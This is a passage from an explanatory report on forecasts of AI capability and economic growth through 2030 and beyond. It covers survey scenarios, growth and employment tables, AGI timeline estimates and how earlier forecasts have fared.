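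Gradual adoption works only if the early uses reveal the dangers of the later ones. If lawyers spent ten years checking AI contract summaries, society would learn a lot about assistants but perhaps very little about agents that run a law practice. A useful trial would have to give agents some real independence in places where people could limit and repair any damage. It would also have to finish before competitors adopted the same systems everywhere, which becomes harder as AI development speeds up.

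## How likely is AI to stay at this level?

Most forecasters expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 but economic growth to stay close to its historical rate. Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities before, so their growth forecast is the safer of the two. Economic data from 2026 are consistent with either a small effect from AI or the start of a very large one.

### Three scenarios for 2030

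*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 401 members of the US public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

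| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "a capable assisting technology for humans" | "an effective collaborator across creative, corporate, and technical arenas" | "capable of competing with the best human minds and workers" |
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Helps laboratories make rapid improvements to existing technology | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
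| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an expert 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Matches or beats every freelance engineer |
| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Runs projects that last several days | Runs a company like a highly competent chief executive |
| Cars | Cannot drive everywhere a person can | Can drive everywhere a person can | Can also drive off-road, and far more safely than people |
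| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly, in some homes | Load one as well as most people, in any US home | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

A capability counts if some AI system has it, works about as reliably as a professional, and costs no more than the professional's pay, even if nobody uses the system.

The probability of the slow scenario differs from the probability that AI remains an assistant, because the scenarios describe what AI can do and "task-assisting" describes how people use it. Although the slow scenario sounds most like task-assisting AI, AI could also remain an assistant in the moderate scenario, where people still run companies and firms could still choose to check most of its work.

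### What the 61% measures

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 61% |
| AI specialists | 38% | 46% | 16% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 55% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 59% |

The widely reported figure of 61% is the average probability that economists gave to the moderate and rapid scenarios together. The economists imagined a panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matched AI at that time, and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The figure is therefore not the share of economists who expect one of the two scenarios, or the probability that AI will do everything in the moderate description.

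The panel has to choose one of the three options, so "slow" also covers a world in which AI has hardly improved since 2025. If AI became very good at software but was very bad with dishwashers, the panel would have to decide which mattered more.

Estimates also varied widely around the average. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

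Before answering, respondents saw the results of a similar question from June 2025, in which experts' answers averaged 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Those experts were forecasting what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone who was certain that 55% of the panel would choose "moderate" should have answered 55% to that question, but 100% to the one in the new survey. The earlier figures may have influenced the later answers even though they measure something different.

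Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed their survey. The researchers' own summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the participants as "leading economists", but only two of the 69 were selected for being well known. The sample also had too few experienced and North American economists, and giving them more weight lowered the median growth forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%.

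### How much of the slow scenario AI has already passed

AI has most clearly passed the slow scenario in software. Claude Opus 4.6 could do about half of METR's 12-hour tasks in February 2026, although the margin of error was wide. METR's times are a fair comparison for freelance work because METR times people who are new to a project, as freelancers usually are. Agents did worse on OpenAI's own research tasks, completing 35% of those that take four to eight hours without help. AI has therefore probably passed the condition for self-contained jobs, but not for work inside a large company's systems.

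The scenario's claim that AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems already looks out of date in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The claim may still be true of sciences that depend on laboratory work.

For office work, the slow scenario expects AI to match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. In Mertens and colleagues' study, about half of the AI answers were as good as an average worker's, and the models tested included some from 2023. The best models of late 2026 have probably met this condition for writing. It is harder to tell whether they have met it for errands such as booking a family holiday. It is also unclear whether they could resolve most customer complaints alone, because the best-known study of customer support measured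 how much AI helped human staff.

The slow scenario may still describe more progress in physical work than has happened so far. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human help. It also describes a world where no car can drive everywhere a person can, which remains true, since robotaxis operate only in selected areas.

The slow scenario describes AI in 2030, but AI in late 2026 already exceeds it in software and mathematics. A panel in 2030 would probably choose it only if progress nearly stopped or the panel gave robotics a lot of weight, so the economists' 39% for this scenario now looks too high.

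### Why rapid progress and ordinary growth can go together

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth. "Overall" is what people expect given their own views about AI.

| Group | Period | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| | 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
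| | 2045–49 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| | 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| | 2045–49 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast comes close to the 30% annual growth that some observers treat as transformative. The economists' median of 3.5% is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. In their overall forecasts, the typical economist gave about a 10% chance to growth above 5% in the late 2040s.

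Timing explains why the forecasts can combine rapid AI progress with ordinary growth in the 2020s. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the years up to the end of 2029. Much of the economic effect would come after that.

Economists also expected firms to be slow to use what AI could do. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario was that AI would assist 24% of work hours in 2030. In mid-2026, workers saved roughly a third of an hour for each hour that AI assisted. At that rate, assisting 24% of hours would save about 8% of all working time. If people turned all the saved time into output, this would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth over five years. The economists' growth forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios differ by slightly less, 1.3 points.

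The economists gave other reasons for caution, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and political instability could offset some of what AI adds to output. Some economists thought that rapid progress might itself reduce output, by causing social unrest or leading large numbers of people to leave work.

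The forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to defend. In the rapid scenario, firms would by then have had at least fifteen years to adopt AI that can run companies and compress years of research into weeks. Yet the economists' forecasts imply that the US economy in 2050 would be only 25% larger in that scenario than in their overall forecast. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making about 11% of the economy's work free would produce that difference. An economy with such capable AI could grow this slowly only if adoption stalled, bottlenecks were unusually severe, or something else went badly wrong.

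Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. Economists may also have found it hard to take the rapid scenario literally. Either would make the forecasts too low. But no rich country has ever sustained double-digit growth, and predictions that a new technology would break this pattern have usually been wrong.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

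Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, not about whether it will arrive.

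This result arises partly because the growth forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios are close together. An economist who moved 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise expected growth by only about 0.26 points. Among people who expect rapid progress to bring 15% growth, the same disagreement about AI would matter far more. Two respondents could also imagine different kinds of AI within the same scenario, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics.

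### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Its members include computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. In February 2026 they answered a shorter version of the Karger survey. The median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% among the experts in the main survey, and the slow scenario 24%, compared with 30%. Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was almost the same, at 2.7%. The panel has a different mix of experts, so the higher figure for rapid progress does not necessarily mean that people had changed their minds.

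Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly everything differ by decades, partly because they define that point differently.

- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's views in spring 2026. Its definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.
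- On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system by July 2026. Their combined forecast was October 2032. The system has to pass several specific tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, and the assembly of a model car.
- The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. It was a detailed story of one plausible future, and its writers did not all expect events to move that fast.

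In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If this trend continued from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would complete half of month-long tasks by about the middle of 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would do so less than a year later, in the spring of 2028.

Someone who expects general AI in 2050 must think either that the trend will slow a lot or that long software tasks are a poor guide to other work. The second view has some support. In METR's tests in late 2026, AI was still weak at work that requires judgment, and trends in software tasks don't show when that will change. A forecast for every non-physical occupation also depends on the last one AI learns to do, which could take much longer than a typical one.

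### How earlier forecasts have fared

Past forecasts of AI capability have often been too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

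One surprise is weak evidence, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, but this was not the only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Another of the panel's forecasts may have underestimated AI's progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. If mathematicians confirm that the result settles the prize problem, AI will have reached this milestone about a year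 after the forecast.

Forecasts of ordinary growth have held up better so far. The economists in the Karger survey expected output per worker-hour to grow by about 2.0% a year in 2025–29, and it grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is only one year of data, and almost any forecast based on recent history would have done as well. Still, predictions of large social effects from capable AI have been wrong more often than predictions of the capabilities themselves, as in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts.

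The record suggests that moderate and rapid progress are more likely than the survey estimated. It gives less reason to change the economic growth forecasts, since AI capability has already risen faster than expected without a visible boom.

### Two readings of the same data

AI has had little visible effect on total employment, even as more people use it. Korinek and colleagues point out that this fits two very different futures. AI's economic effects may stay small, in which case existing institutions could cope by making small adjustments. Or the economy may be at the very beginning of a much larger change in the role and pay of workers, which might require new ways for people to receive an income.

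Current data cannot distinguish a path to incremental AI from a path to transformative AI because the two begin in almost the same place. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios all start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027.

The next table lists measurements that would distinguish the scenarios. "Cognitive jobs" are managerial, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of US workers. The figures for the start of 2030 are the model's own results, and those for the start of 2028 come from applying its S-shaped adoption curves.

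| Measurement | Mid-2026, or without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI, start of 2028 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Share of the economy's work done with AI, start of 2030 | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
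| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Rise in other workers' pay relative to cognitive workers' pay | 0% | 0.7% | 6% | 51% |

The share of work done with AI should give the earliest warning, because people have to use AI before it can affect output or jobs. But it is easy to misread. Workers report using AI for 6.3% of their hours, and comparing that figure with this table would wrongly suggest that the extreme scenario is well ahead of schedule. The change in a single series over time is more informative than its level.

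The Karger survey provides a better comparison for hours of assisted work. Economists expected AI to assist 8% of hours in 2030 in the slow scenario, 13% in the moderate one and 24% in the rapid one. The share will reach about 11% by the start of 2030 if it keeps rising by about the same number of percentage points each year, and about 15% if it keeps growing by 28% a year. Even the lower figure is above the slow scenario's 8%, but this is only weak evidence against that scenario because the economists started from a lower estimate for 2024 (3.35%) than the current series gives (4.1%).

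Unemployment and pay need to be considered together, because a low unemployment rate alone would not rule out the extreme scenario. In the main version of that scenario, cognitive workers' pay in 2030 is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and 17.9% of them are unemployed. If employers could cut pay freely, only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed, a lower rate than today's, but their pay would be 42% lower. If employers hardly cut pay at all, their pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but unemployment would reach 24%.

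Workers' share of income is more reliable in this respect. When Korinek and colleagues varied how easily the economy can add capital, the share stayed between 41% and 49% in the extreme scenario and between 55% and 57% in the substantial one. But the share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fall of one or two points would prove little.

These measurements track the size of AI's effect. The share of AI use that automates tasks is a better guide to whether people still direct the work, and it ranges from 50% in the modest scenario to 90% in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues cite data in which about half of conversations in Claude's chat service look like automation, as do about three quarters of uses in which other software calls the model. A lawyer who delegates a contract review may still read the result carefully, so firms would also need to record how much of AI's output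 a person checks, as the software company in He and colleagues' study did.

If the share of work done with AI is about 2% at the start of 2028, that would count strongly against the extreme scenario, at least on its schedule. It would not rule out a transformation in the 2030s or 2040s, because a large change that starts late at first looks like a small one.
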